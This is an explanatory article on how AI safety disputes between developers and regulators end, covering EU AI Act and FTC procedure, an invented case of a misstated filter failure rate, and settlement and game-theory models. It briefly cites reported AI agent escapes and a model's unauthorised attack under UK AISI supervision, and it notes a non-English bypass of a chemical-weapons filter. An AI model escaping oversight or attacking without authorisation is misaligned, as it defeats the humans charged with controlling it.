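# How safety disputes between AI developers and regulators are settled or enforced

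## What a safety dispute is and the ways it can end

Governments have begun to supervise companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), using both laws written for AI and older laws on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. Disputes arise when, for example, a company considers its model safe enough to sell, or an accident too small to report, and regulators disagree. These disputes may end in a private exchange of letters or in court.

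A developer is a company that builds AI models or systems. (The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, uses the word "provider".) A regulator is a public body that can demand information from a developer, make findings about it or impose duties on it. They are in a safety dispute when they disagree over whether the developer's system or conduct was unsafe, or over whether the developer was candid about it. In the US, a developer can face legal action over a misleading safety claim even if nobody was harmed, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), counts as deceptive any material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably.

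In an informal resolution, the two sides agree on a fix without any legally binding act. The developer repairs the fault, perhaps makes promises in a letter, and the regulator closes the case. A settlement is a negotiated end whose terms bind the developer. In the United States it often takes the form of a consent order, which the developer agrees to, usually without admitting fault, and can be penalized for breaking. In the EU counterpart, the developer offers commitments, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes them legally binding and ends its action in return. Formal enforcement means that the regulator imposes a measure, such as an order, a fine or a suspension, or sues to have a court impose one. A case can also end because the regulator finds nothing wrong. Escalation is a move from a milder step to a more coercive one within the same dispute.

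### An invented dispute, from signal to court

Suppose a developer called Merrow sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe and the United States. Its published safety report gives a failure rate below 1 percent for the model's filter against questions about chemical weapons. In January, Merrow's own testers get past the filter in 9 percent of attempts when they write in Finnish or Hungarian. The team schedules a fix for the next version, but nobody corrects the report. Merrow and its numbers are made up, but the procedures below are those of the AI Act and the FTC.

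In March a small firm that sells a chemistry tutor built on Merrow's model notices the Finnish problem. A regulator can learn of such a problem from a complaint, an audit, a press report or the developer itself. The FTC lists letters from consumers and businesses, congressional inquiries and articles among the possible triggers for an investigation. The tutoring firm writes to the European Commission. The Commission's general complaints tool does not take complaints about the duties that apply to general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. A separate channel serves companies that build on another company's model, and another lets insiders, such as a Merrow engineer, report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

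At this point Merrow knows nearly everything about the fault and nothing about the complaint, while the reverse is true of the Commission. The public knows about neither. Merrow can still repair the filter quietly, wait, or come forward. Coming forward would be self-disclosure, in which a developer reports its own failure before a regulator finds it. Merrow doesn't know that its chance to claim credit for self-disclosure is running out.

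The Commission's AI Office, which handles general-purpose models, may now talk to Merrow informally. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* of the AI Act provides for an optional "structured dialogue" before any formal request. In the United States the first contact may be an access letter, which asks for documents but does not compel anyone to provide them. Merrow's lawyers learn that somebody has noticed the filter, but they have to choose a response without knowing how much the officials know. If they produce the January results, repair the filter and correct the report, the matter may well end in an informal resolution. If they describe an isolated bug and the officials later find the January results, the rest of the dispute will be harder for Merrow. According to a practitioner's account in Antitrust magazine (2017), agency staff grow suspicious of every later statement from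 a company that has misstated facts. Staying out of informal talks also carries a risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that, of the companies that received the Commission's first compulsory requests in August 2026, more than 30 had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal dialogues.

Disputes settled informally may never become public, so public records will overrepresent those that escalated. This makes it harder to study how safety disputes end.

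Merrow's lawyers choose the isolated bug explanation. The Commission is not persuaded and sends a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The FTC's version, the civil investigative demand, can require written answers and testimony as well as existing documents. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for a false answer, so Merrow now learns what the officials suspect. It can now answer fully, contest the demand, or leave January out of its answer. Leaving out January would be reckless, because a misleading reply is punishable whatever the truth about the filter. Waiting for the time limit to expire is not much better. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for cases against general-purpose models, gives the Commission five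 years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

A compulsory request does not always lead to a penalty. JD Supra's *The Art of Responding to an FTC CID*, an account from the defence side, describes some demands that end with the agency closing the file and others that lead to settlement talks. FTC investigations are generally non-public before a complaint, though the agency may confirm one that the target has announced. The Commission acknowledged its August requests about model safety without naming the recipients. State attorneys general can be more public. For example, the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena of OpenAI a day later in a press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

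Merrow hands over the January results. The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends its preliminary findings, a written statement of what it believes Merrow did wrong. Merrow has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the Commission's file for the first time. Some documents are available unredacted only to outside lawyers and technical experts hired by Merrow, who may not share the contents. Both sides can now estimate how the case would go, because the regulator has facts about the model that it lacked before and Merrow no longer has to guess at the evidence against it. This makes it a natural moment to bargain. The nearest American equivalent is the complaint, which the FTC may issue once it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The EU regulation does not itself require the Commission to publish preliminary findings, so the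 public may still know only that a case exists.

Suppose that Merrow offers to retrain the filter in every EU language, pay for an outside test twice a year and correct its report. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to make such commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, if Merrow offers them in a structured dialogue before the Commission requests measures. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a developer breaks its commitments, which implies that the two sides can still reach an agreement after proceedings have begun. Under an American consent order, Merrow would give up its right to judicial review without admitting liability. The FTC would then publish the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. In many cases, the public first learns the facts from that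 publication. The regulator accepts the deal without knowing whether the new filter will work, while Merrow has a better idea but also has reasons to sound confident.

If the talks fail, the Commission can require Merrow to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine the company. It must take account of any binding commitments Merrow has made when setting the fine, so commitments can help the company even if they don't end the case. The FTC would instead try its complaint before an administrative law judge, whose decision can be appealed to the commissioners. Either way, Merrow can then go to court. A US court of appeals can review the FTC's order, and under the European Commission's text of *Article 101* the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In court, each side has little left to hide from the other, much of the argument becomes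 public except for business secrets, and the decision is made by people neither side controls.

Disputes do not always follow these steps in order. The Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach. The target of an FTC case sometimes first learns of it through a temporary restraining order. The later European steps are largely untried for AI models. In December 2026 a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings within weeks.

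### Why a settlement is a kind of enforcement

Merrow offered commitments only after the Commission had its documents and had written down a case, not in March, when it thought nobody was looking. Practitioners describe the same order of events in the US. According to the IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), the FTC division that ran the investigation drafts a proposed settlement, and the company generally chooses to negotiate. The company already knows the charges when it bargains. The negotiations take a few months and end with a vote of the commissioners. This account covers US privacy cases from almost a decade ago, and the AI Act has no comparable record yet. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Act's commitments closely resemble those in EU competition law, where companies also offer remedies to a regulator that could otherwise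 act against them.

A consent order also makes it easier for the regulator to act against the developer later. Suppose that Merrow signs an FTC consent order promising accurate failure rates in every language, and a year later its Hungarian figures are wrong again. The FTC would need to show only that Merrow broke the order, not that the figures were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Each violation of a final order carries a civil penalty, which a federal court sets. A developer that settles therefore avoids a finding of fault but accepts a stricter rule that applies only to it. Informal resolutions create no such rule, which is much of their appeal to developers and a good reason for a regulator to refuse one when it doubts the company's word.

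### Audits, incident reviews and the people who carry them out

An audit is a planned check of a developer's practices or models by someone outside the team responsible for them. An incident review examines a particular failure to establish what happened, why, and what should change. If an auditor had tested Merrow's filter in English in December, the filter would have passed, and the certificate would have been accurate but irrelevant to the later failure in Finnish. A reviewer in April would start from that failure and work backwards to find that the January results never reached the people who wrote the safety report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. The Institute has also reviewed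 an incident of its own. In October 2026 it published an inquiry into an attack that a model under its supervision had attempted without authorisation.

An evaluator, or adviser, is a body that examines models but cannot itself compel a developer to do anything. The UK government stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for what is now the AI Security Institute, that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreement and can become uncertain. In October 2026, a minister said the UK had been given access to safety-test the latest models, a month after reports that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers (Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An evaluator can also act with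 a regulator's power. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, after checking their contracts with the developer over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer must then give them access even if it objects to them.

The main bodies that oversee AI developers are these:

- The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU, while national authorities take most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out.
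- The US Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair and deceptive business practices, by AI developers as by most other companies.
- US state attorneys general enforce state law, sometimes jointly, as in the multistate investigation that The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* covered.
- Data protection authorities enforce privacy law when developers use personal data to train or run their systems.
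- Road safety authorities, such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, deal with defects in driving software.
- Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute test models by agreement and report what they find.

### What the evidence has to answer

Merrow's case turned on a few choices, and each of them raises a question that an invented story cannot settle.

Past cooperation may make settlement more likely. Merrow's lawyers lost the officials' trust in the spring and were still negotiating without it months later, while a developer with a clean record might have ended the matter with a letter. But companies that cooperate may also have less to hide, so settlement counts alone cannot show that cooperation was the cause.

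Audits and incident reviews may not build trust. An outside test in Finnish could have reassured the AI Office or given it evidence for a fine. A developer that expects a test to lead to a fine has a reason to commission narrow tests.

Stronger powers can help or harm cooperation between regulators and developers. Many regulators follow what scholars call responsive regulation, in which they start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not cooperate. This strategy needs a credible threat in reserve. Without one, a regulator depends on the goodwill of the companies it oversees and may drift towards serving them, which is known as capture. If the threat is too heavy, a developer's engineers may stop talking to officials without a lawyer present, and the developer may take longer to share safety results.

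## Economic theory of settlement and escalation

Economists began to model lawsuits in the early 1970s, mostly those between two private parties. Litigation costs money whoever wins, so two sides that expect the same result do better to settle on that result and save the legal costs. The models try to explain why some disputes go to court anyway. With some adjustment, they also apply to regulators and AI developers, and they can be used to calculate how much trust helps disputes settle.

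### The settlement range

The regulator has a case against Merrow, the invented developer whose filter failed in Finnish, and both sides are considering a settlement. The chance of a finding against Merrow is p, and the total cost of that finding is F. Fighting the case costs Merrow c, in legal fees, engineers' time and bad press, and costs the regulator k.

If Merrow fights, it expects to lose pF + c, so it will accept any terms that cost it no more than that. The regulator expects a fight to yield pF but has to spend k to get it, so it will accept any terms worth at least pF - k. The settlement range lies between these two figures, and its width is c + k, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting.

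Suppose F is €100 million, p is 0.6, c is €15 million and k is €5 million. The regulator will accept at least €55 million, and Merrow will pay up to €75 million. The amount they agree on within that range depends on their patience and bargaining skill.

Suppose instead that Merrow's lawyers put the chance of a finding at 0.3, perhaps because they doubt that the officials can interpret the January tests. Merrow then offers at most 30 + 15 = €45 million. The regulator still puts the chance at 0.6 and wants at least €55 million, so they don't settle.

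In general, the two sides do not settle when the regulator's estimate of p exceeds the developer's by more than (c + k)/F. With Merrow's figures that is 20/100, so a settlement is possible as long as the regulator's estimate is no more than 20 percentage points higher. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of this literature, credit a version of this condition to William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould. They consider it indisputable that two sides with no price in common will fight, but much less obvious that two sides with a price in common will always settle, since each may hold out for a better price.

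A heavier fine can send more cases to court, which legislators may not expect, because the same disagreement about the regulator's chance of winning then involves more money. If F is only €50 million, Merrow, with its estimate of 0.3, will pay up to €30 million, and the regulator, with its estimate of 0.6, will accept as little as €25 million, so the two now settle. The effect weakens if both sides spend more on bigger cases, as they probably do.

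### Audits, and terms other than money

An audit can restore the settlement range. Suppose Merrow and the regulator agree on a testing firm, and its report moves both of them to p = 0.5. Merrow will now pay up to €65 million, and the regulator will accept as little as €45 million. If the report instead moves both to 0.9, the range runs from €85 million to €105 million, so they can still settle, but Merrow pays much more. They can settle even if the report is wrong, as long as both believe it, although the public may be worse off.

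Settlement depends on both sides believing the audit report. If only the regulator believes it, and raises its estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 while Merrow's stays at 0.3, the gap between them widens from 30 points to 50. The gap also widens if Merrow picks a friendly tester and becomes more confident as a result. An audit can therefore make a dispute harder to settle if one side distrusts the auditor.

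The arithmetic so far assumes that the regulator wants money. Regulators usually don't keep the fines they collect, and they care more about whether the model is safe, what the next developer will conclude from the case, and how they will look if the model fails again. The figure pF - k then stands for the value the regulator places on fighting. The two sides can put different values on the same terms. Merrow, at 0.3, will give up at most €45 million. Retraining the filter in every EU language and paying for outside tests might cost it €30 million, while the regulator might value the result at €60 million because it removes the danger that started the dispute. Both prefer those terms to a fight, even though no sum of money would have satisfied the two sides. Withdrawing the model from Europe, by contrast, could cost Merrow €400 million, while the regulator might value it at €80 million.

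The two sides can also have different amounts at stake. A finding may scare off Merrow's customers and invite private lawsuits, costing it €150 million while the regulator still values the finding at €100 million. Merrow, still at 0.3, then pays up to €60 million, and a deal is possible again. A regulator with a new law has a reason to hold out for more, because a court ruling on what the law means would help it in every later case. If that ruling is worth an extra €25 million to the regulator, and a finding costs Merrow only €100 million, they may go to court even when both agree that p is 0.6, because the regulator will not take less than €80 million and Merrow will not pay more than €75 million.

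### What only the developer knows

Merrow's lawyers may be wrong in their estimate of 0.3, or they may know something the other side doesn't. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) shows how unequal information alone can stop two rational sides from settling. In its model, the defendant knows its own chance of losing. The plaintiff knows only how that chance varies among defendants, and has to choose a settlement demand on that basis.

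Suppose that developers in Merrow's position all have its costs, but half are badly exposed, with a 0.8 chance of losing, and half are mildly exposed, with a 0.4 chance, so the average is still 0.6. A badly exposed developer will pay up to €95 million to settle, and a mildly exposed one up to €55 million. If the regulator demands €55 million, everyone pays. If it demands €95 million, half of the developers pay and the other half go to court, where the regulator expects €40 million in penalties less €5 million in costs, or €35 million per case. The higher demand brings in €65 million on average, so the regulator chooses it, and half of the cases go to court even though nobody has misjudged anything.

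The regulator's choice depends on what share of developers it thinks are badly exposed. If the share is below one in three, the lower demand pays better and every case settles. A record of candour among developers therefore helps keep cases out of court, because a regulator that expects little concealment asks for less. A suspicious regulator asks for more and ends up fighting the developers with the best defences. Trust also benefits developers that haven't earned it. When the regulator asks everyone for €55 million, a badly exposed developer saves €40 million because the regulator can't tell it apart from its more careful rivals.

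An audit that revealed each developer's exposure would let the regulator settle every case, at €95 million for a highly exposed developer and €55 million for a mildly exposed one. But a mildly exposed developer would gain nothing from the audit, because it also expects to lose €55 million if it goes to court. To get such a developer to open its files, the regulator has to give it a share of what both save by settling.

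Sometimes the developer makes the first offer. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde introduced models of this kind, in which the offer carries information. Suppose a mildly exposed developer offers €35 million, the least the regulator would take from it, and a badly exposed one offers €75 million. The badly exposed developer will be tempted to offer €35 million too, so the regulator has to refuse the low offer and go to court about two times in three to make the bluff unprofitable. Most of the low offers it refuses are then honest. Merrow could be telling the truth about an isolated bug and still be taken to court, because a developer with something to hide would have told the same story.

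Bebchuk also used his model to study how the likelihood and size of a settlement depend on the stakes, litigation costs and the rules on who pays them. These factors are easier to observe than private knowledge, so his theory is easier to test than most accounts of trust.

### The cases that reach a court

If some disputes are more likely to settle than others, those that reach judgment are an unrepresentative sample. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, modeled which disputes reach judgment. Their model places each dispute on a line by how far the defendant's conduct strayed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins whenever the conduct falls short of the standard and loses otherwise. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the case's position on the line with some error.

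Disputes tend to reach court when the case is close, because near the standard a small difference between the two sides' readings produces a large difference in p. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard and gives itself a 50 percent chance, while the defendant places it one standard deviation lower and gives the plaintiff 16 percent. On Merrow's figures, that 34-point gap is enough to prevent a deal. If both readings were two standard deviations further below the standard, the estimates would be 2.2 and 0.1 percent. The readings would differ by as much as before, but the two sides would settle because both would be nearly certain that the defendant would win.

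Priest and Klein also predicted that, if both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs should win closer to half of trials as both sides get better at guessing the outcome, whatever the legal standard. This prediction has held up less well than the idea of selection itself. Priest and Klein thought that about 99 percent of American disputes settled, which would have put real cases close to the limit where the prediction holds. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate nearer to two-thirds, and the rate in other countries often at 20 percent or lower. When one side knows more than the other, the better informed side tends to win at trial. With the half-and-half mix of developers above, a regulator would win 60 percent of cases if it fought them all, but it wins only 40 percent of those it does fight.

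A few studies have compared settled cases with tried ones. Studdert and Mello had experts review medical malpractice files and found that 10 percent of the claims involving a real medical error went to trial, against 23 percent of the claims without one. Klerman found the opposite pattern, with stronger cases more likely to be litigated, in private prosecutions from a period in the thirteenth century when judges took jury verdicts even if the parties had settled. Juries found the accused guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and 37 percent of the settled ones. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York found almost no difference between settlement amounts and the expected value of trials.

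The disputes that reach court therefore usually differ from those that settle, but the direction of the difference varies by field. Early court rulings on AI safety will not reliably show how often developers are at fault, and a regulator that loses most of these cases may still have been right in most of the disputes it settled. Court cases should also be more common while a law is new, because both sides must then guess what it requires.

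### The same two sides, again and again

Few companies build the most powerful models, and they will deal with the same regulators for years. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models such a relationship as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other, but both do worse if both try it than if both cooperate. In each round, the firm complies or evades, and the agency is flexible or strict.

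Scholz's example comes from air pollution in California. One manufacturer persuaded its local agency that a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the rules required, and saved millions of dollars. In another district, a firm and an agency fought over a similar rule for years, and the firm ended up installing the smallest scrubber it could get away with. Scholz estimated that cooperation cost the firm about $2 million a year and cut emissions by 100 tons, while a legal battle cost about $3 million a year and cut them by 75 tons. He then imagined how each side could exploit the other. A firm that misleads a flexible agency spends only $1 million and cuts 50 tons. If the agency accepts the new method and later demands the scrubber as well, emissions fall by 125 tons and the firm pays $4 million. The firm and agency that cooperated knew about both dangers. The firm reported its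 progress in formal letters, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

The equivalent of the last danger is that a developer hands over its own test results and is fined based on them, or that a regulator accepts a promise of repair and learns a year later that nobody made the repair.

Whether cooperation lasts depends partly on the firm's payoffs, which are T for evading a flexible agency, R for cooperation on both sides, P for a legal battle and S for complying with a strict agency. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The agency plays tit for tat, so it is flexible with any firm that complied in the last round and strict with any firm that evaded. The discount factor w is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A firm that always complies earns R in every round, worth R/(1 - w) in total. A firm that always evades earns T once and P from then on, worth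 T + wP/(1 - w). Complying is better when w is above (T - R)/(T - P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

A firm has a cleverer option, however. It can evade, comply for one round while the agency is strict, and evade again once the agency has relaxed. That is worth (T + wS)/(1 - w²), and it pays unless w is also above (T - R)/(R - S). If S is 0, this second threshold is 2/3, so 2/3 is what cooperation needs. The totals for a firm facing a tit-for-tat agency show the difference:

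| Discount factor w | Always comply | Always evade | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At 0.6, the firm does best by alternating between evasion and compliance. An AI developer following this strategy would stop evading after each scandal and start again once regulators closed the case.

Scholz used a discount factor of 0.8 for an average industrial company. The factor is lower if the company cares less about later years or doubts that there will be another round. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect its reputation with an agency, and the same would be true of a developer convinced that the next two years will decide who wins the market. Slow detection also lowers the factor. If the agency takes two years instead of one to find out what a firm did, each round lasts twice as long and the factor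 falls from 0.8 to 0.64, just below the 2/3 needed for cooperation in the example.

Agencies can also change the payoffs. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10 percent cheaper, and to 0.24 if it gives them lower penalties. The threshold depends on the difference between the penalties for cooperative and evasive firms, so raising all penalties by the same amount does not change it.

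If the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms in particular, the threshold rises to 0.92 and most firms stop cooperating. Lighter supervision is part of the reward for cooperating, and closer monitoring takes it away.

Researchers have since used games of this kind to model AI developers. Scholz presented his figures as hypothetical and left measuring real payoffs to later work. His model also assumes that at the end of every round the agency learns what the firm did, which is optimistic for software that few officials can inspect.

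### Responsive regulation

In 1992, Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, turned tit for tat into a general strategy called responsive regulation. The firms in Scholz's model care only about money, but Braithwaite had interviewed managers in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and many of them sometimes chased profit and sometimes did costly things because the law or their conscience required it. Persuasion alone gives managers who are chasing profit a reason to cheat. Starting with punishment insults those who are acting conscientiously, and whole industries then learn to resist. Cooperating first, punishing evasion and forgiving firms that reform suits both motives, so the regulator doesn't have to guess which one is driving a firm.

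Ayres and Braithwaite arranged the regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because regulators should use it most. Warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties follow, and suspension or loss of a licence is at the top. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on the model, describes such pyramids as "sanction ladders that have coercion as the last resort".

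The middle of the pyramid matters because developers don't believe the threats of a regulator that has only one drastic sanction. Suppose the regulator could only take Merrow's model off the market. Withdrawal would cost Merrow €1 billion. It would also cut off the businesses that had built on the model and bring on a court challenge and calls from angry ministers, which the regulator would pay €200 million to avoid. Getting the false failure rate corrected is worth only €20 million to the regulator, so it would lose €180 million by carrying out its threat. For a fault of this size, Merrow can work this out and ignore the threat. A €30 million fine is a much smaller threat, but if it costs the regulator only €5 million to impose, Merrow has to take it seriously because the correction is worth more than that to the regulator.

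The drastic sanction is still useful against a developer that has ignored the smaller ones. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, concedes that the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid is expensive and requires a capable state. Fines won't stop a company that no longer responds to money, so the top of the pyramid has to include a way to halt the activity itself. The strategy also fails when the regulator will deal with a firm only once, because a firm that cares only about profit will then cheat.

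### Capture, and a seat for outsiders

Under responsive regulation, officials use discretion and build long relationships with the companies they supervise, which are also good conditions for capture. Scholz's pollution example shows how capture could happen without bribery. In any single round the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does, but tit for tat makes flexibility worthwhile in the long run. If the industry rewards flexible officials with political support that the agency values as highly as 26 tons, the agency will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade in every round. If the agency's critics instead reward only strictness, the agency will be strict with everyone, and firms will lose their reason to volunteer anything.

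Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, in which a public interest group acts as a third party. The group would receive all the regulator's information, join the negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take a violator to court. If officials went easy on an evasive firm, the group could act without them. Rival groups could compete for the role, which would make it harder for a company to befriend whoever holds it. Ayres and Braithwaite didn't want to prevent all leniency, since some of it, such as letting a firm use the thicker oil, serves the public. They called their case for tripartism purely theoretical and invited others to test where it holds. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says more bluntly that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

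Critics doubted that the new party would behave better than the old ones. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so giving these groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection is strong for AI, where the groups that might be given these powers include rival companies, companies that buy from the developer, and campaigners with fixed views on whether anyone should build these systems. Adding a party also makes leaks more likely. Merrow's January results, for example, explain how to get past a filter against questions about chemical weapons, and every extra reader might leak them. A developer will also write fewer documents if it knows an outsider may use them to sue.

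### When more power means less candour

The last point applies to regulators too. Suppose Merrow has found its fault and thinks the regulator has a 0.3 chance of discovering it unaided. If the fine F is €100 million, silence costs Merrow €30 million on average. If the regulator takes €80 million off the fine for self-disclosure, coming forward costs €20 million, so Merrow discloses the fault. If the fine doubles to €200 million but the reduction stays at €80 million, silence costs €60 million on average and disclosure costs €120 million, so Merrow keeps quiet. With an 80 percent reduction, disclosure would cost only €40 million and Merrow would still come forward. When the reduction is a percentage, the size of the fine doesn't affect the decision, and Merrow discloses if the share of the fine it would still pay is smaller than the chance of discovery. A regulator can therefore get more disclosures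 by becoming better at finding faults, but may get fewer by raising fines if the reduction is a fixed amount.

Heavier fines can also discourage a developer from looking for faults. Suppose a test in Finnish would be worth €20 million to Merrow in product improvements. The chance that a fault exists is 25%, and a written test result would raise the regulator's chance of proving it from 10% to 50%. At a fine of €100 million, the test adds €10 million to Merrow's expected penalties, so the company runs it. At €300 million, it adds €30 million, which is more than the test is worth, so Merrow skips it. A legal duty to test prevents this only if officials can tell a thorough test from a token one.

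### Predictions to test

Enforcement records, experiments and actual AI disputes could bear out these predictions or contradict them.

1. Disputes settle more often once both sides have seen the same evidence, even when the evidence is bad for the developer.
2. Audits lead to settlements when both sides accepted the auditor beforehand. An audit that only one side trusts makes no difference or hardens the dispute.
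3. Where the two sides disagree about what the law requires, a higher maximum fine sends more disputes to court. If fights become rarer after such an increase, higher stakes have probably made both sides more cautious.
4. Developers agree more readily to add a safeguard than to withdraw a model or delay its release.
5. Regulators and developers fight a larger share of their disputes in the first years of a law than after courts have interpreted it.
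6. A record of openness earns a developer milder demands. Openness is less common among developers that are short of money or expect the race to be over soon.
7. Regulators with several moderate sanctions obtain more voluntary repairs than regulators that can only ban a product.
8. Heavier fines reduce self-disclosure and in-house testing unless the credit for coming forward grows with the fine. Better detection increases self-disclosure.
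9. If a regulator supervises the developers that volunteer information more closely than the ones that don't, fewer of them volunteer.
10. Giving outsiders access to the negotiations makes lenient settlements rarer, and developers put less in writing.

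## Game models and simulations of AI regulation

The firm in Scholz's model calculates years ahead what evasion will cost it. Most models of AI regulation use evolutionary game theory, in which players calculate much less. Each player belongs to a large group, such as developers or users, and follows a fixed strategy. Players from different groups meet at random and collect payoffs. Occasionally, a player compares its payoff with that of another member of its own group and may copy the other's strategy, so strategies with high payoffs spread and the rest die out.

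The chance that one player copies another is usually 1/(1 + e^(-βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly players respond to payoffs. If the other player earns 4 units more (payoffs are in arbitrary units), the chance is 60 percent at β = 0.1 and 98 percent at β = 1. Modelers add rare random switches, so a strategy that has died out can return, and then calculate the share of time each group spends on each strategy. For very large groups, they use the replicator equation, in which the share x of players using a strategy grows at the rate x(1 - x)d.

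### When enforcing pays

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three groups: users, developers and regulators. In each encounter, a user adopts an AI system or refuses it, a developer builds it safely or unsafely, and a regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. With the values they use for cheap regulation, the payoffs when the user adopts are:

| Developer | Regulator | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
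|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lenient | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lenient | 4 | 4 |

The user gains 4 from a safe system, but gains less or even loses from an unsafe one. If the user refuses to use the system, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer still pays for its precautions and a regulator that enforces the rules still pays its staff.

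In this model, the regulator gets a higher payoff from being lenient, whatever developers and users do. Regulators therefore become lenient over time, and developers then drop their precautions. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because no strict regulators remain to impose it. Users keep adopting AI if even an unsafe system is of some use to them, and otherwise stop.

Suppose a government now pays regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. If x is the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe, enforcing beats leniency by

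-0.5 + x(1 - y)(reward - 0.5),

where the first 0.5 is the cost of enforcing and the second the cost of punishing. With a reward of 2 and every user adopting, enforcement pays only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers, for their part, find safety worthwhile only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The two groups can then chase each other in a circle. Enforcement makes developers safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return.

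The other remedy is for users to adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lenient regulator then loses the 4 units it gets from adoption, which adds 4x to the gain from enforcing, where x is the share of users willing to adopt on this condition. Enforcing is then worthwhile even if every developer is safe, as long as x is more than one in eight. If enforcing costs 5 instead of 0.5, the gain from adoption is too small to cover it, and regulators enforce only if they also earn large rewards for catching unsafe developers.

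This result depends on where regulators get their money. Alalawi and colleagues consider regulators that may be self-interested, such as private audit firms to which a government delegates enforcement. Such a firm could well lose its income if users stopped trusting its certificates, but the European Commission's AI Office would not lose its budget if people stopped using Merrow's model. The game model also assumes that regulators don't care about safety itself. An agency whose officials do care might enforce the rules without any reward, and the finding that leniency always wins would not apply to it.

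### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government should pay private auditors under a proposal for regulatory markets. In these markets, the government sets safety targets and developers must hire a licensed private body to check that they meet those targets.

The developers are in a race. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 100 to a developer that wins it at safe speed, and precautions cost 1. Skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize worth 1.5 times as much, but brings a 60 percent chance of a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing. Two safe developers each win half the time and earn 49 on average, while two reckless ones each earn 0.4 × 1.5 × 50 = 30. A reckless developer always beats a safe one and earns 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 on average, so each is tempted to skip precautions,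 although both do better if neither does. A good auditor catches 60 percent of reckless developers and slows them to half the safe speed. A reckless developer racing a safe one then earns only about 44, less than the 49 it would earn by taking precautions.

Good auditors cost 1 more to run than cheap ones, which catch nobody. If the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer caught, good auditors still lose money. Developers can see how good their auditor is before they choose whether to behave safely, so they behave safely under a good one. The good auditor then earns no bounty and loses 1, while the cheap one breaks even. All the auditors end up cheap, and the developers go back to racing. A larger bounty would not change this, since a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

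Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back if the auditor is found to have missed unsafe work. A good auditor then earns 0.2, while a cheap one keeps nothing because its developers are reckless. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of a good audit. If cheap auditors could catch half of the reckless developers, they would sometimes keep the money, so the payment would have to be at least 1.33.

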